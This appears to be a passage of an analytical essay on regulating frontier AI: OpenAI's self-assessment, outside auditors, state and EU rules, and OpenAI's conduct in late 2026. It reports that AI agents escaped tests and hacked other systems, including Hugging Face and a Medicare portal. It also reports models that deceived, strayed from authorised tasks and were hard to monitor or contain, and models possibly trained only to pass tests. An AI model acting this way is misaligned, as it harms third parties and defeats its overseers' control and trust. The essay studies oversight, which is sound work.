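In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in The New Republic two days after the interview, Aronoff (2026) argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

The coverage gives her some support. Politico's article discussed OpenAI's lobbying for outside evaluators, but most later headlines were about what Altman thought the world should put up with. The press can spend a week debating whether he is callous without changing what any company must do.

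But his opinions also have consequences while so few rules exist. If OpenAI alone decides which of its models are too dangerous to sell, it matters what its chief executive considers too dangerous. Public statements can also be useful to regulators. Uthmeier's lawyers based part of their motion on what OpenAI's leaders had said about slowing down.

Aronoff's point is strongest if one imagines Altman leaving OpenAI. His successor might not share his refusal to run a 10% risk of mass death, and might accept even 15%. California's thresholds would remain in force until legislators changed them. The interview is a fair guide to how OpenAI may behave for now, but it is not a safeguard.

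### The trouble with judging oneself

OpenAI writes its own standard for dangerous models, tests models against it and decides what to do with the results. Marcus compared this to asking cigarette companies "to make their own safety decisions". He thought OpenAI had already compromised by releasing GPT-6 Astra, which he said was harder to monitor than its predecessor. He was arguing against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who he thought trusted giant corporations with trillions at stake to police themselves.

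Huang's view has some merit, because a company worth a trillion dollars has a lot to lose from a disaster and its engineers know its models better than any inspector does. Tobacco is also an imperfect comparison, because cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while Altman often talks about the danger of AI. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the disaster, and it may lose customers to a rival every week it waits.

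Self-assessment can go wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of failing a safety test each time. The developer runs the test, the model fails, and the staff reasonably suspect a fault in the set-up. They fix something minor and try again. If they allow themselves four attempts, the chance that the dangerous model passes at least once is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

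Testing can produce a misleading result without anyone lying, if people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike than in results they like. An outside tester who saw all four attempts would be much harder to mislead than one who saw only the last.

The problem grows with the number of companies that judge themselves, because one company's caution doesn't protect the public from another's mistake. If six developers each had a dangerous model and an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one released its model would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

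Outside auditors help only if they are free to report bad news, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to keep it happy. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem at factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory picked and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. AI models are harder to measure than factory pollution, so the effect may not be the same, but the method would be easy to copy.

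### The outside checks

The White House accord of 29 September is the newest check and legally the weakest. It covers independent assessment and internal controls, but Tangermann called it "toothless" and only "morally binding". The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

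For the first month, an auditor may have no common standard to apply. That is a small problem, since it could use the time to learn what controls each company has. The bigger problem is that the accord is voluntary, so a company that got a bad audit could carry on without breaking any law. The accord might still gain some force indirectly, because a state could accuse a company of deceiving consumers if it advertised that it met the standards when its auditor had found otherwise. Florida is already making that kind of claim.

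State laws impose firmer duties, mostly about disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires published safety plans, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's law will set a 72-hour deadline and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from that date would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before the company told the Australian agency. Neither law would necessarily have helped, because the breach hurt nobody and so may not have been a critical safety incident, and because the reports go to state officials rather than the victim.

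Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held, models could complete tasks nearly seven times as long in January 2028 as in December 2026. The first mandatory audits would then examine systems quite unlike the ones that led Illinois to require them.

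The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine equals about 11 days' revenue, compared with about 13 minutes' revenue for a first violation in New York.

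The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect the ChatGPT that Europeans use but perhaps not the internal research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

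| Check | Starts | Who examines the model or the company | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors and internal safety teams | Embarrassment, and possibly a deception claim |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mostly the developer, which must report to the state | Legal penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Mostly the developer, which must report to the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
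| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, once a year | Depends on enforcement by the state |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since 2 August 2026 | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or loss of market access |
| Florida's injunction | Only if the court grants it | Third parties | Contempt of court |

None of these texts adopts Altman's line, and no regulator could enforce it without a published threshold. He could state a threshold in advance and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed it.

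### OpenAI's conduct from September to December

Until outsiders can do that, the best evidence about OpenAI's line is how the company behaves when safety becomes expensive.

On 28 September, the day Florida filed its motion, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This counts against Marcus's prediction, twelve days earlier, that OpenAI wouldn't choose safety under pressure. Nobody had suggested that the model was about to cause a catastrophe, so OpenAI was applying a stricter standard than the one Altman gave Politico. But this is only one case, and OpenAI might have found the decision much harder if a rival had just released something better.

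By 9 October, OpenAI had announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

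Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's evidence. A company may legitimately protect secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule. But OpenAI had asked METR, among others, to help assess the Hugging Face intrusion, and evaluators learn a lot from candid conversations with staff. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an engineer who isn't sure what he may tell METR will probably tell it less. A written rule on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluators, would reduce the danger without settling the dispute.

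In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. This fits Altman's suspicion in September that progress on alignment would set the company's pace. The claim is hard to verify from outside because nobody can see when OpenAI would have released its models under the old requirements.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and its "Critical" cyber rating for the model was candid. It is harder to judge whether the release was consistent with shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed the deception and the straying from authorised tasks, or it may only have trained the new model until it stopped showing those faults in the tests. To tell the difference, an independent tester would have to run both models through tests that OpenAI hadn't seen and publish both sets of results.

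On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

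The report gives no number for "many", and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. It doesn't show that either company had crossed Altman's line or was about to, but it does suggest that people who knew the models well doubted that anyone could make a credible safety case for releasing them. Altman had said in September that OpenAI shouldn't even train a model without such a case.

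According to Axios, staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its internal models did most of the damage at Hugging Face and all of it at the Medicare portal. For Altman, another drawback is that if OpenAI kept its best model and used it to produce medicines or software for everybody else, a single lab in San Francisco would have the technology and distribute the benefits.
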